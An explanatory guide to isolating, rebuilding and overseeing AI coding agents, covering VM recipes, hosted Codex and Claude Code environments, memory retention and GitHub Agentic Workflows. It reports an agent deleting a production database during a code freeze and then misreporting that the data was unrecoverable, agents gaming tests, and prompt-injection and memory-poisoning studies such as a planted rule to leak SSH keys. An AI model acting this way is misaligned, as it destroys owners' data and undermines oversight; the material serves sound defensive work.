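A recipe also relies on the defaults of the program that runs it, and these can give the environment broad access. Lima, a program for running Linux VMs on Macs and Linux computers, shares the user's entire home directory with a new VM unless configured not to. The setup on metachris.dev starts from a template without that sharing, then adds one shared folder created for the purpose.

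Many recipes install the latest version of everything. The commands in *Safe Yolo Mode* fetch the current Ubuntu image and the latest releases of Go and each agent, so two servers built a month apart could easily differ in dozens of packages. If the project's tests pass on the old server and fail on the new one, the developer can't easily tell whether the agent's work or an update caused the failure.

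Pinning means naming an exact version, such as `pandas==2.2.3` in an example from OpenAI's documentation for its hosted sandboxes. It removes that uncertainty for the packages it names, and it gives some protection from a newly published malicious release, because the recipe will not install it. But pandas depends on other libraries, and the installer chooses their versions again each time unless a *lock file* lists those too. Programs that update themselves, as some coding agents do, will replace the pinned version at the next release unless automatic updates are turned off.

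Pinned software does not receive security fixes, so somebody has to update the version numbers regularly and rerun the tests. For a server that runs for one afternoon, the developer can reasonably pin the agent and the project's libraries and let Ubuntu install its current security updates. The servers will then differ slightly from one another, but mostly in ways the developer wants.

### First-boot scripts, Vagrant, container images and NixOS

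The common kinds of recipe differ in how exactly they reproduce a machine.

| Recipe | What it fixes | What can still differ between two builds |
|---|---|---|
| First-boot script | Users, names of packages, commands | The starting image and every unpinned download |
| Vagrant | The same, plus the VM's size and shared folders | The starting image, unless pinned, and every unpinned download |
| Container image | Every file, once somebody has built the image | Nothing in the files, unless somebody builds the image again |
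| NixOS with a lock file | The exact source of every package, and the system's settings | Mainly data kept outside the recipe |

A first-boot script repeats the installation each time a new environment starts for the first time. This method is the easiest to write and works at most hosting companies, but it gives the same result only if every site the script downloads from still offers the same files.

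Vagrant is a program that creates VMs on a developer's own computer from a file called a Vagrantfile. Casperson, in *Sandboxing local AI Agents*, uses one to make a sandbox for Claude Code with 4 GB of memory and six processors. The agent runs as a user without administrator rights, so it cannot install system software. The VM shares only the folder that holds the developer's code, which requires turning off Vagrant's default sharing of the folder it starts from. These settings are all in the Vagrantfile, so a colleague who runs it gets the same restrictions.

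The colleague may not get the same software, though, because Casperson's file upgrades every Ubuntu package while it builds the VM. The file can also stop working even if nobody edits it, because it starts from a public image on Vagrant Cloud. Casperson warns that these images are being phased out and that users will eventually have to store their own.

A container image avoids these problems by saving the result of an installation. Everyone who starts the same image gets the same files, even if the original download sites no longer exist. The instructions for building the image, usually in a Dockerfile, can produce different files each time they are run, like any other installation script. A team that wants identical environments should therefore share the image and keep the Dockerfile for building the next one.

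An image in this format can also run in a VM with its own kernel, instead of as a container that shares the host's. clawk, a tool for running coding agents locally, converts a container image into a VM disk on the first start, and later starts take seconds. DigitalOcean's microVMs, in public preview since October 2026, also run container images with their own kernel. The owner can therefore choose a convenient way to build the environment and still isolate it as strongly as security requires.

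NixOS, a version of Linux, goes furthest in making rebuilds repeatable. One set of files describes the whole system, including its users, services and packages, and a lock file records the exact revision of the package collection it uses. Two people with the same files should get the same programs, even years apart. However, NixOS is hard to learn, and Stapelberg acknowledges its reputation for being hard to adopt.

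Someone who wants a few tests fixed doesn't need that precision. It matters most to people who compare many runs, such as evaluators who need to know that a better score came from the agent and not from a newer compiler.

### Stapelberg's microVM

In Stapelberg's NixOS configuration, each microVM has eight virtual processors, 4 GB of memory and an 8 GB disk. It starts within seconds, partly because it reads most of its software from the *Nix store*, the folder where the host already keeps programs, instead of needing its own copy. The VM cannot change that folder. Anything it adds to its own view of the store is held in memory and lost at shutdown.

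When Stapelberg updates the programs on the PC, the VMs use the new versions the next time they start, so they need no separate updates. Claude Code comes from a more frequently updated package collection than the rest of the system, because the stable collection lags behind the agent's releases.

Stapelberg describes the VMs as ephemeral, meaning that nothing remains on disk unless the configuration keeps it. The configuration keeps four things:

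- the workspace, a folder on the PC with the project's source code
- the VM's SSH host keys, by which the PC recognises the VM when it connects
- the folder with Claude Code's settings and login
- the 8 GB disk, which holds the `/var` directory, where Linux programs store logs, caches and other data of their own

Everything else disappears at a restart, including the home directory with its command history and any programs the agent installed there. A restart therefore cleans up most accidental damage. It is less effective against an attacker, who could leave something in the surviving folders.

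The folder with Claude Code's settings is the most exposed of these because all the VMs share it. If a malicious web page tricked the agent in the Emacs VM into adding an instruction to those settings, the agent in the other VM would read it the next time it started. A separate folder for each VM would prevent this, but the user would have to log in once per VM.

To rebuild the VM completely, Stapelberg would have to stop it, delete the file containing the `/var` disk, download the source code again, create new SSH host keys and start with an empty settings folder. NixOS would then supply the rest from the configuration. These steps are not difficult, but restarting the VM does not carry them out.

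The agent can contact any outside address from its VM. The VM's traffic leaves through *network address translation* (NAT), which lets the VMs share the PC's address and keeps strangers on the internet from connecting to them directly. Stapelberg also turns off the firewall inside each VM, for a faster start and "less hassle", so two VMs running at once can connect to each other's services. Nothing in the published configuration keeps a VM from contacting other devices on the home network.

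An open network suits VMs without private data, but anyone who copies the configuration to work on confidential code would need to add an egress allowlist. That step would be easy to forget, because Stapelberg suggests giving Claude the article and asking for "the exact same setup".

### Codex in the cloud

Hosted services carry out the same steps for the user. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* explains what happens when someone gives Codex a task in the cloud:

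1. Codex starts a container from an image called `universal`, which includes common programming languages, and downloads the user's repository into it.
2. A setup script installs whatever else the project needs. During this phase, the script has internet access and can read secrets that the user has stored, such as a token for a company's private package collection.
3. Codex removes the secrets.
4. The agent starts work. It has no internet access unless the user has allowed it.
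5. The agent presents its answer and a list of its changes, and the user can open a pull request.

Because of this order, the stored secrets are gone before the agent starts reading files and running commands, even if the user has turned on internet access.

The setup phase is less well protected. The packages the script installs can run their own code while the internet and the secrets are both available, so a malicious package could steal a token before the agent starts. On the rented server, the developer installed the libraries before adding any key. Codex users can't always do that, because they may need the token to download the libraries. Using a token that can only read packages limits the damage if it is stolen.

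A setup script can also undo the third step by writing the token into a settings file, as some package tools do when they log in. Deleting the stored secret will probably leave that file where the agent can read it, so the script should delete such files before it finishes.

Removing secrets also rules out some work. *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a Python program that called several language models, so it needed its keys whenever the agent tested it. Codex's ordinary environment variables last for the whole task, but the agent can read them. The tests could use a fake model service instead, or the project could move to a system with a credential proxy.

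Running the setup script for every task would be slow, so Codex saves the state of the container after setup and reuses it for up to 12 hours. When a new task begins, Codex switches the saved copy to the right branch of the repository and runs a *maintenance script*, if the user has written one, to update libraries that have changed since the copy was saved.

Codex discards the saved copy early if anyone changes the setup script, the maintenance script, the environment variables or the secrets, but not if the project itself changes. If a developer moves the project to an incompatible version of its database library, the old library may still be in the saved copy, and somebody has to press "Reset cache". On business plans, everyone who uses the environment shares the saved copy, so resetting it also makes colleagues wait for the next setup. Sharing is also a security risk, because a malicious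 package that gets in during setup will be in every task that starts from that copy.

Without a working cache, a long setup delays even small tasks. In *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, another forum post, a user with an Elixir project reported a setup of 13 minutes or more, much of it spent preparing a code-checking tool. Tasks that changed a few lines took 15 minutes, even after OpenAI introduced caching. Ten such tasks in a day would include over two hours of setup. Such delays tempt people to keep one environment running for weeks.

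Claude Code's cloud sessions follow a similar plan with some different choices, which Anthropic sets out in its documentation:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| New environment | Container | VM with Ubuntu 24.04 |
| Network during setup | Open | Same setting as for the agent |
| Stored secrets | Available during setup only | No dedicated store |
| Saved copy lasts | Up to 12 hours | About seven days |
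| Changes that force a new setup | Setup script, maintenance script, variables or secrets | Setup script or permitted network addresses |

The most important difference is the network setting. A Claude Code user who chooses no network access cannot install packages in the setup script, because the restriction applies there too. Installing first and cutting the network afterwards would probably not work either, because changing the permitted addresses makes the script run again. The user has to rely on software that comes with the VM or files in the repository.

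Claude Code's saved copy contains files but no running programs. If the setup script starts a database, the database will be installed but not running in later sessions, and Claude has to start it. The copy is saved only if the script finishes within about five minutes. The Elixir project's script would have exceeded that limit if some of the work had not been moved elsewhere.

### Rebuilding and restoring

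Restoring a snapshot and rebuilding from a recipe both give the owner a working machine. Restoring is usually faster, but it brings back everything that was on the disk when the snapshot was taken, whereas a rebuild installs only what the recipe lists.

A flaw in Node.js, the program that runs many coding agents, could let an attacker run code on an affected machine. On 25 October 2026, DigitalOcean announced that it had rebuilt the standard images for its hosted agent service, Harness Runtime, with a repaired version. New sessions used these images automatically, but existing sessions kept the old software, even after being paused and resumed. Saved copies of those sessions also kept it, as did new sessions started from the copies. To get the repaired version, customers had to delete their sessions and create new ones from their configuration files. Customers with custom images had to rebuild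 those first.

A snapshot can bring back a compromise in the same way. Suppose an agent installs a malicious package on Monday and nobody notices. On Tuesday the developer saves a snapshot before a risky upgrade, and on Wednesday the upgrade fails. Restoring Tuesday's snapshot undoes the failed upgrade, but the malicious package is still installed.

Rebuilding from `agent.yaml` would remove the malware unless the recipe itself installs the malicious package on every new server, or the developer copies the infected project folder from the old server to the new one. Many tools keep that folder on purpose. clawk leaves the code and the agent's conversations on the host when it destroys a VM, and since November Harness Runtime has offered workspaces whose files outlast the session.

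After a suspected compromise, the developer should rebuild from a version of the recipe that predates the problem, take the project from a reviewed commit, and issue new keys. The developer should not carry over the old settings folder or the agent's saved conversations, but can copy them somewhere no agent will read them if they are needed to investigate what happened.

Snapshots remain useful for undoing ordinary mistakes. On a Linux host with libvirt, a standard set of tools for managing VMs, saving one takes about ten seconds by metachris.dev's account, and going back takes one command:

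```
virsh snapshot-create-as project1 --name clean
virsh snapshot-revert project1 --snapshotname clean
```

The safest snapshot to keep is one from before any agent ran or any key arrived, like the one in the rented-server example. metachris.dev recommends a version of this for VMs on a desktop computer, with one prepared VM that serves as a base and a fresh copy of it for each experiment. The base must stay clean, because every copy inherits its contents. Anyone who logs in to GitHub on the base, for instance, puts a GitHub key in all the later copies. Even a clean base gradually goes out of date, so the owner should rebuild it from the recipe whenever an important security fix appears. (How often to wipe the working copies is a separate decision.)

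### Checking that a rebuild worked

A rebuild can go wrong without any visible error. The cloud-init message `status: done` means that cloud-init has finished, but a command in the recipe may still have failed. For example, if a download site was unavailable for a minute, the server could be left with no agent or no firewall.

Some hosted services are stricter. In OpenAI's Agents API, the agent doesn't start if a setup command fails, and the developer's program can check whether the environment's status is `connected` or `failed`. Claude Code's cloud sessions also don't start if the setup script reports an error.

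On a rented server, the developer can run a short test. Before deleting the old server, the developer leaves an empty file on it called `/var/tmp/old-server`. After the rebuild, and once the project and its libraries are in place, these commands run on the new server as the `agent` user:

```
cloud-init status --wait
ls /var/tmp/old-server
sudo -n true
codex --version
cd ~/project && ~/venv/bin/python -m pytest
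```

The first command should report `status: done`. The second should fail to find the file. If it finds the file, the developer has restored a copy of the old disk or logged in to the old server by mistake. The third command should also fail, because the agent should not have administrator rights. The version of Codex should match the recipe, and the project's tests should give the same results as before, including the failures in this example. If all the results are as expected, the developer runs the network tests from the rented-server example and then adds the key.

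Users of a setup like Stapelberg's can check that a rebuild is complete by leaving a marker file in each place where data could survive, including the settings folder and `/var`. The markers will still be there after an ordinary restart but should be gone after a complete rebuild.

It is best to try the first rebuild while the old server still works. The developer can create a second server from the recipe, run the test on it and compare the two. Anything missing from the new server was probably a change somebody made by hand, which is much easier to find while the old server still exists. At DigitalOcean's prices, running both for an hour costs about seven cents.

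## Should the environment be wiped after each task or kept?

Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for every session, because a reused one can carry contamination from one session into the next. Fly.io, a hosting company, argues that agents should keep a machine for as long as it is useful. An owner can wipe some things and keep others, which makes the two positions easier to reconcile.

### What wiping removes

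Suppose an agent needs a GitHub token on Monday to publish a library, and on Tuesday it reads bug reports from strangers. Neither task is especially risky alone, but if the token is still on the disk on Tuesday, someone may be able to steal it by planting instructions in a bug report. The two tasks together complete Willison's lethal trifecta. Deleting the environment on Monday evening prevents this, even if the owner has forgotten about the token.

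Wiping also exposes hidden changes. An agent that can't get a test to pass may install a package or change a system setting without mentioning it. The test then passes on that machine but fails on machines without the change. Rerunning the test in a new environment reveals the problem while the owner still remembers the task.

Leftovers from earlier work can also mislead the agent. Anthropic has seen Claude search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander et al., 2026) reports a more worrying case with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The researchers planted a rule in a project's instructions that required every new file to include code exposing the user's private SSH key. Haiku complied in six of ten first sessions and in all ten follow-up sessions. They think it was less likely to treat the rule as suspicious in the follow-up sessions because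 a file from the first session already contained the code.

### How a planted instruction survives

A language model retains nothing between sessions. The harness gives an agent memory by saving text and adding it to the model's input in later sessions. This text may be a project instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md for Codex, or notes the agent has written about its user.

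*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) gives the example of an email falsely claiming that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might record the claim as a preference and forward every later invoice too, long after the email is no longer in its input.

To measure how often this happens, researchers added one malicious instruction to something an agent read in its first session, then gave the agent ordinary tasks. All five memory systems saved the instruction in some form, in 61% to 99% of runs. The agent then did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the system. When the researchers tuned the instruction to each system, the range rose to 30–71%. In one system, Letta, the attack still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.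 A long history of harmless conversations weakened the attack in all five systems but stopped it completely only in Letta.

Coding agents' instruction files seem harder to tamper with. In early tests, Gadgil and colleagues could not reliably get Claude Code or Codex to overwrite these files by showing the agents malicious outside text. One likely reason is that the memory systems process every session automatically, whereas a coding agent has to decide to edit a file that it treats as authoritative.

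But a malicious rule can get in other ways, such as when a user copies a stranger's configuration, and then it tends to stay. Claude Opus 4.7 never obeyed the rule about the SSH key, but the rule was still in the file at the end of all ten two-part trials. A weaker model that opened the project later might obey it.

Text can also enter an agent's long-term memory through scheduled work. OpenClaw wakes at intervals to check for new messages and posts. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) found that these background runs shared a session with the user's conversations, so text the agent read while nobody was watching could end up in its long-term memory. A fix proposed in February 2026 would remove some routine entries from the session's record but would still run background work and conversations in the same session.

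An attacker may change settings instead of memory. Microsoft warns of new scheduled tasks, permanently approved tools, and new permissions for outside apps to use an account. Wiping the machine removes the scheduled tasks and tool approvals if they are stored there. The account's provider stores the app permissions, so the owner has to revoke them on the provider's site.

### Fly.io's case for keeping the machine

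In January 2026 Kurt Mackey, then Fly.io's chief executive, wrote in *Code And Let Live* that "ephemeral sandboxes are obsolete." His first complaint was that an agent has to spend time reinstalling the project's libraries in each new environment, whereas human developers do not set up a new computer for every change they make.

Mackey thinks agents also need lasting storage. Developers who know the disk will be wiped set up databases and file stores elsewhere just to give the agent realistic data. Sandbox services also impose time limits that suit short jobs but not an agent that spends hours testing a slow outside service. On a lasting machine, the agent can run the program it has built, read the error logs and fix problems. Mackey had been running a home-made program for managing the family's devices on such a machine for a month and saw no reason to stop.

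Fly.io sells the machines Mackey recommends, called Sprites, and Mackey acknowledged the sales pitch. The company later made Sprites its main business, as it announced in *Turn And Face The Strange*.

A Sprite is a Firecracker microVM with a 100 GB disk. Creating one takes a second or two because Fly.io keeps a pool of identical empty machines ready. According to *The Design & Implementation of Sprites*, by Mackey's colleague Thomas Ptacek, a separate storage service holds the permanent copy of the disk, and the server's own drive holds only a temporary copy. A Sprite can therefore move to another server without losing its files.

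After 30 seconds of inactivity, a Sprite goes to sleep and costs almost nothing until something wakes it. At first, sleeping stopped any running programs because only the disk was saved. According to Fly.io's later *Everyone says computers now*, sleeping Sprites now keep their memory too, but programs have to reopen any network connections that closed during sleep.

Snapshots, which Fly.io calls checkpoints, are just as quick. In Ptacek's design, the disk consists of blocks that never change after they are written, plus a list of the blocks currently in use. A checkpoint saves only the list, which takes about 300 milliseconds. Restoring a checkpoint brings back the old list and restarts the environment in about a second. Fly.io has since rebuilt the storage but kept checkpoints.

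In *Fly's new Sprites.dev addresses both developer sandboxes and API sandboxes*, Willison (2026) was enthusiastic about Sprites and disclosed that Fly.io sponsors some of his work. He saw Sprites as a safe place for coding agents to run without permission prompts and as a way for other programs to run untrusted code. For the second use, he suggested preparing a Sprite, saving a checkpoint, running the code and then returning to the clean checkpoint, which is much closer to wiping the environment after every task than to keeping everything.

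Fly.io estimates that a four-hour coding session costs about 46 cents, but Willison calculated that a Sprite using all its processors and memory around the clock would cost about $655 a month.

Thoughtworks (2026) concluded that Sprites give up the simplicity of throwaway containers for better recovery, and advised teams to consider both. Even Ptacek doubts Mackey's broader prediction that most software will become small personal programs running on machines like these. Ptacek would build and test a program on a Sprite, then move it to ordinary hosting.

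Mackey is right that reinstalling the same tools wastes time, but an image with the tools already installed saves most of that time without keeping everything else the agent has left behind. Figma, which makes design software, starts environments before they are needed and has cut the wait for a new one by 90%, according to QCon AI's *Beyond the Sandbox* (2026). Fly.io itself has announced a way to clone new Sprites from a template, which would let an owner give every task a clean machine with the right tools.

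Storage is a stronger argument for keeping the environment, because a program that people use every day can't be wiped every hour. The developer could store its data outside the machine, but for a hobby project that may be more work than it is worth.

Checkpoints make accidents easier to undo, but they don't replace backups. In *Unrecoverable sprites after checkpoint restore*, a post on Fly.io's forum, a customer reported Sprites that would not start after a restore and said that none had ever been recovered. Checkpoints can also preserve secrets. An agent inside a Sprite can read its last five checkpoints, so it may still find a key in an earlier one after the owner has deleted the key from the disk. To be safe, the owner has to revoke the key.

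Owners who prefer wiping should also check their hosting company's defaults, because closing the laptop or pausing the session may not delete anything. According to Fly.io, E2B keeps paused sandboxes indefinitely, while Vercel's snapshots expire after 30 days without use.

### What to keep

Hosted Claude Code already treats different parts of an environment differently. Adwankar, in *The box an agent runs in*, inspected a session from the inside. When the session is idle, the service destroys the running programs but keeps the user's disk for the next start. Claude Code itself is on a separate disk that the agent cannot change, and the login token is replaced each time the machine starts. Other owners can make a similar division:

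| Item | Keep it? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Yes, outside the environment | Somebody has reviewed the changes |
| Installed tools | Yes, in an image | The image predates the agent's work |
| Agent memory | Only what is useful | Somebody has read each change |
| Credentials | No | Each new environment gets new ones, or a proxy holds them |
| Downloaded packages | Yes | The agent cannot change them |

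Source code is the easiest to check because Git shows every change. Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md need at least as much attention as the code, since the harness loads them automatically. If the agent installed a useful tool during a task, the owner can add it to the recipe and discard the agent's copy.

Memory is the hardest to keep safely, because a malicious note can look like an ordinary preference. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this risk in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, using a live OpenClaw installation connected to real email and payment services. Attempts to make it do something harmful succeeded about 25% of the time normally, and between 64% and 74% of the time after the researchers had altered its memory, identity files or skills.

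The same researchers then instructed the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. The share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87% to 5%, but the share of legitimate changes that got through also fell, from 100% to about 6%. Presumably many of the legitimate changes were blocked only because nobody in the experiment approved them.

The agent could write proposed notes to a separate file, and the owner could read them once a day and copy the useful ones into a memory file that the agent cannot edit. One short list a day is easier to read carefully than a prompt for every note. Gadgil and colleagues similarly recommend explicitly reviewing changes to important instruction files and checking memory more strictly when each session starts.

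If a malicious note gets in, deleting it may not be enough. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the agent sometimes wrote new notes that repeated the attacker's instruction. With the memory system A-MEM, about 40% of the later tasks that retrieved the instruction retrieved at least one of these newer copies. Restoring a version of the memory from before the attack is safer. Relying on the agent to clean up is also unwise. GPT-5.2 deleted the planted rule about SSH keys, but it moved another planted instruction, to install an outdated package with known flaws, into the more trusted AGENTS.md.

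Downloaded packages are safe to reuse if the agent can read them but not replace them. *Package Manager Sandboxing* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how Homebrew, a program for installing software, is adopting this arrangement. Homebrew first downloads packages into a writable *cache* (a store of earlier downloads), then installs them offline with the cache set to read-only. An owner can do the same by filling the cache and making it read-only before the agent starts. A lock file that records each package's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, also lets the installer detect a package that has changed since somebody approved it.

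Environments should not share a cache that their agents can change. Packt CloudPro's *When Agents Start Looking for Windows* reported that agents have already influenced one another through such a cache.

### Microsoft's advice on backups

OpenClaw users face this choice whenever they make a backup. Microsoft notes that backing up only `.openclaw/workspace/` saves the agent's working state without the tokens in the full `.openclaw/` directory. A full backup is easier to restore because the owner does not have to reconnect every account, but anyone who steals it may be able to use those accounts. It is also a poor choice after a suspected break-in, since it could restore tokens the attacker has copied.

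The workspace backup is therefore the better default, but it can contain a malicious skill or a false memory, which restoring it would bring back. Microsoft tells owners to review the saved state regularly for unexpected rules and newly trusted sources. It also tells them to replace credentials and reinstall regularly, and to rebuild after any odd behaviour. It does not say how often "regularly" is, which depends on the job.

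### A one-hour task and a long-running assistant

For a one-hour coding task, the owner should start from a clean image and delete the environment once the changes are saved elsewhere. A two-minute setup adds about 3% to the hour. A 13-minute setup, like the one described for an Elixir project on OpenAI's forum, would add 22%, so it would be worth preparing an image with the setup already done.

If a reviewer asks for corrections the next day, the agent can continue from the saved branch in a new environment. The developer may want to keep the old machine overnight in case the tests behave differently elsewhere. If so, the developer should switch it off, revoke its keys, and set a reminder to delete it.

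An assistant that runs for months can't start from nothing every hour, because its value depends partly on what it has learned. Suppose a small company has one that reads industry news and public customer reviews and drafts a daily report. It might follow this schedule:

| When | What the owner or a script does |
|---|---|
| Each session | Starts a new conversation with a short-lived token and the approved memory |
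| Each day | Reviews proposed notes, new skills and changes to scheduled tasks, then backs up the workspace |
| Each week | Rebuilds the machine from the recipe, replaces longer-lived keys and restores the reviewed workspace |
| Each month | Deletes notes that nobody needs and checks which apps can use the assistant's accounts |
| After anything odd | Stops the assistant, revokes its access and rebuilds immediately |

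The weekly rebuild is a compromise. If the assistant runs 20 sessions a day and an attacker takes over the machine unnoticed at a random moment, a weekly rebuild leaves the attacker in control for three and a half days on average, or 70 sessions. A monthly rebuild would allow about 300 sessions and a nightly one about ten. If a script does the whole rebuild, running it nightly may be just as easy as running it weekly. These figures apply only to what the rebuild removes. A malicious note that passed the daily review would return with the workspace.

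The company should also keep some backups for a long time. Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest evaluation incidents. If this company took as long to notice a problem and had kept only 30 days of backups, every backup might contain the malicious note. One backup a month, kept for a year, would probably be enough, and these would take up little space because the workspace is mostly text.

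When something looks wrong, the owner should restore a backup from before the first sign of trouble, not simply the latest one. If nobody can tell when the trouble began, the assistant should start again with an empty memory, and the owner can type in the few preferences that matter.

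## How does the work reach production without giving the agent access?

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneur community SaaStr, was testing an AI agent on Replit, a platform for building and running applications. The project was in a code freeze, when nobody may change the live system. The agent still deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

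Lemkin had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). Neither the instruction nor the freeze blocked the agent's commands. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from production, which he said "should never be possible".

The agent then told Lemkin that the data was beyond recovery, but he tried the rollback and it worked, as he wrote in a post that LatestLY quoted. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry also mentions fabricated test results and fake data. After an accident like this, the owner should check the backups personally instead of relying on the agent's account of the damage.

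Replit offered Lemkin a refund, began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases matters most because it removes the access that made the deletion possible. A rollback cannot undo every kind of damage, as the gym-booking case showed.

Usually, the agent proposes a change, such as a patch, and a person or another program applies it with credentials that the agent never has. An agent that ignores its instructions can then affect production only by submitting a bad proposal. Somebody might still accept that proposal, so proposals need to be checked before they are applied.

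### Four ways to hand over the work

| Channel | Who starts the transfer | Credential the agent needs for it |
|---|---|---|
| A person copies files out | The person | None |
| The agent exports a patch | A person or script outside the environment | None |
| The agent pushes to a restricted branch | The agent | A token that can write to that branch |
| The agent submits a staged output | The agent, by recording a request | None that can change the live system |

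Copying files out suits one person with one server. The laptop connects to the server, so the server doesn't need a key to anything. But if the agent changes three files in a folder of 500, the developer gets all 500 and can't easily see which three changed.

A patch solves that problem because it contains only the changes. The developer in the rented-server example collected one over SSH, and a script could do the same whenever an agent finishes. Text changes are easy to read in a patch, but a changed image or compiled program appears as a block of unreadable characters.

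Pushing to a branch is more convenient when the work needs several rounds of review, since the agent can respond to comments without anyone transferring files. It also requires the most trust. An ordinary GitHub token with write access covers a whole repository, so the owner has to protect the other branches with rules or a proxy like the one in Claude Code's hosted sessions. A push may also start automated jobs, so the owner needs to know which secrets those jobs can read.

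Staged outputs also work for actions that do not change files, such as posting a comment or closing a bug report. They take the most work to build, so most people will want to use an existing system.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub (2026) put such a system, GitHub Agentic Workflows, into public preview on 11 June. It runs coding agents such as Copilot, Claude Code and Codex inside GitHub Actions, the company's service for running automated jobs on temporary VMs. The agents typically sort bug reports, investigate failed tests and update documentation.

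The repository's owner writes one file for each workflow. The body contains the agent's instructions in ordinary English. The header sets when the workflow runs, what the agent may read, which addresses it may contact and which changes it may request. A compiler turns the file into a normal GitHub Actions workflow. GitHub explains that edits to the body take effect at the next run, but edits to the header take effect only after someone recompiles the file. Colleagues can therefore see a change of permissions in the compiled file before they accept it.

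In GitHub's *Under the hood*, an account of the design from March 2026, the company assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it should not. Ordinary Actions jobs offer little protection against this, because every program on the VM can read the same environment variables and settings files, including any keys in them. GitHub therefore splits each run into stages:

1. A filter removes untrusted content before the agent can read it.
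2. The agent works with read-only permission and records the changes it wants.
3. A second agent looks for threats in the recorded requests.
4. A separate job with write permission checks the requests and carries them out.

By default, the filter is strictest in public repositories, where the agent sees only content from the repository's owners, members and collaborators. According to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, content becomes more trustworthy when a maintainer endorses it, for example by merging it. A workflow that sorts strangers' bug reports has to switch the filter off, because the filter would hide those reports.

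The agent runs in a container on the temporary VM, behind a firewall that allows outbound traffic only to approved destinations. It does not automatically receive the repository's secrets. A proxy in another container holds the key for the model, and a gateway holds the keys for any other tools. GitHub's *Security Architecture* cautions that other code in the agent's container may also be able to use the model proxy. Other credential proxies have the same limitation.

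A coding agent also needs compilers and other programs, which would be tedious to reinstall in the container. GitHub instead lets the agent read the VM's file system so that it can use the programs already installed there. GitHub hides the contents of selected folders by covering them with empty ones.

To open an issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and tasks), the agent calls a tool that writes the request to a file and returns an identifier. The issue does not exist yet, so the identifier shows only that the tool has recorded the request.

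### Limits on what the agent can request

GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists several dozen types of request, most with a default limit. By default, a run can create one issue, one comment and one pull request, though the owner can raise these numbers. The limits keep a confused or hijacked agent from sending maintainers hundreds of requests. According to GitHub's *Example* of automated maintenance, the system blocks any type of action that the header does not list. However, if the owner lists none, the run can still create one issue.

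The owner can narrow a permission further, for instance to issues whose titles start with "[bot]". Some repositories use labels to start other workflows, so the owner can also block labels by pattern. A blocked label stays blocked even if it also matches the list of allowed labels.

Two defaults are looser than a cautious owner might expect. An agent allowed to submit reviews can approve pull requests unless the owner restricts it to comments, as GitHub recommends. The system also lets through the first ten mentions of bots such as @copilot in a text, and a mention can start another agent. The owner can set that limit to zero.

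GitHub also removes secrets, hidden comments and control characters from the text of each request, and replaces links to unlisted sites with "(redacted)". Otherwise, a hijacked agent could put stolen data in a link or leave instructions for the next agent in a hidden comment.

By default, a code patch can change at most 100 files and be at most 4 MB. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* also describes a list of protected files, which includes the project's list of libraries, agent instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, and the folder that holds the repository's automated workflows. The system rejects a patch that changes any of these files. The owner can instead have it open an issue so that a person decides, or can lift the restriction. A workflow that updates libraries needs one of these exceptions because it has to edit the list of libraries.

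### Threat detection and the write job

Before anything reaches the repository, a second agent examines the recorded requests, the patch and the original instructions. It normally uses the same model service as the first agent but has different instructions and no write permission. GitHub's *Threat Detection* specifies that the second agent's answer contains true-or-false values for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, plus a list of reasons. If any value is true or the check crashes, the system makes none of the requested changes. More recent documentation mentions a "caution" result, which prevents automatic merging until somebody has independently reviewed the change.

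The owner can switch this stage off, or add conventional scanners to it in case the model misses a threat.

The last job receives only the permissions its task requires. Creating an issue requires write access to issues, while creating a pull request requires write access to code and pull requests. The job's token can come from a GitHub App, a registered program that obtains short-lived tokens when it needs them.

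GitHub prevents the agent from using the write job to read files. When the agent asks to attach a file to an issue, a program without write permission reads the file first, and the write job receives only the contents. If the write job opened whatever path the agent named, the agent could name the file that holds the job's token.

For a pull request, the job applies the agent's patch to a new branch created from the latest version of the code. If somebody has changed the same lines in the meantime, the job instead creates the branch from the version the agent started with, and the pull request shows the conflict for a person to resolve.

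Some changes may succeed while others fail, and GitHub does not undo the ones that succeeded. The agent can make one request depend on another, so that a comment announcing a fix appears only if the fix succeeds. If the write job fails, someone with admin or maintainer access can replay the recorded requests without running the agent again. They can also replay requests that threat detection blocked, which helps after a false alarm but also lets an administrator in a hurry override the check.

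The agent cannot bypass these controls on its own, but the owner can, either by granting the agent direct write permission in the header or by adding a custom job with its own credentials. GitHub describes both as separate trust boundaries, which the list of permitted requests does not constrain. In strict mode, the compiler rejects write permissions for the agent.

### When a person has to approve

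In the technical preview, pull requests from these agents always needed human approval before a merge, according to ITdaily's *GitHub launches Agentic Workflows for automated repository management*. An experimental option now lets a workflow merge pull requests itself if the tests have passed, any required approvals are in place, and reviewers' comments have been resolved, according to GitHub's *Glossary*. A change to GitHub's documentation adds that the option never merges into the default branch, which is usually the one that a live website runs from.

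Most smaller actions need no approval. Once the owner has enabled comments or labels, the system publishes them as soon as they pass the checks. Pull requests start as drafts by default, and the agent cannot change that setting.

The owner can require approval for any of these actions by adding a job that waits for a named reviewer before the write job starts. GitHub's servers enforce the wait, so nothing the agent writes can bypass it. Threat detection runs first, so the reviewer doesn't have to read proposals that the system would reject anyway. The owner can also withhold the write credentials from the write job until the reviewer approves.

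To avoid approval fatigue, the owner can reserve this step for actions that are hard to undo. GitHub's jsweep workflow, which tidies up code, instead limits how much there is to review. GitHub says each run proposes one small draft change or none, and each proposal expires after two days, even if nobody has reviewed it.

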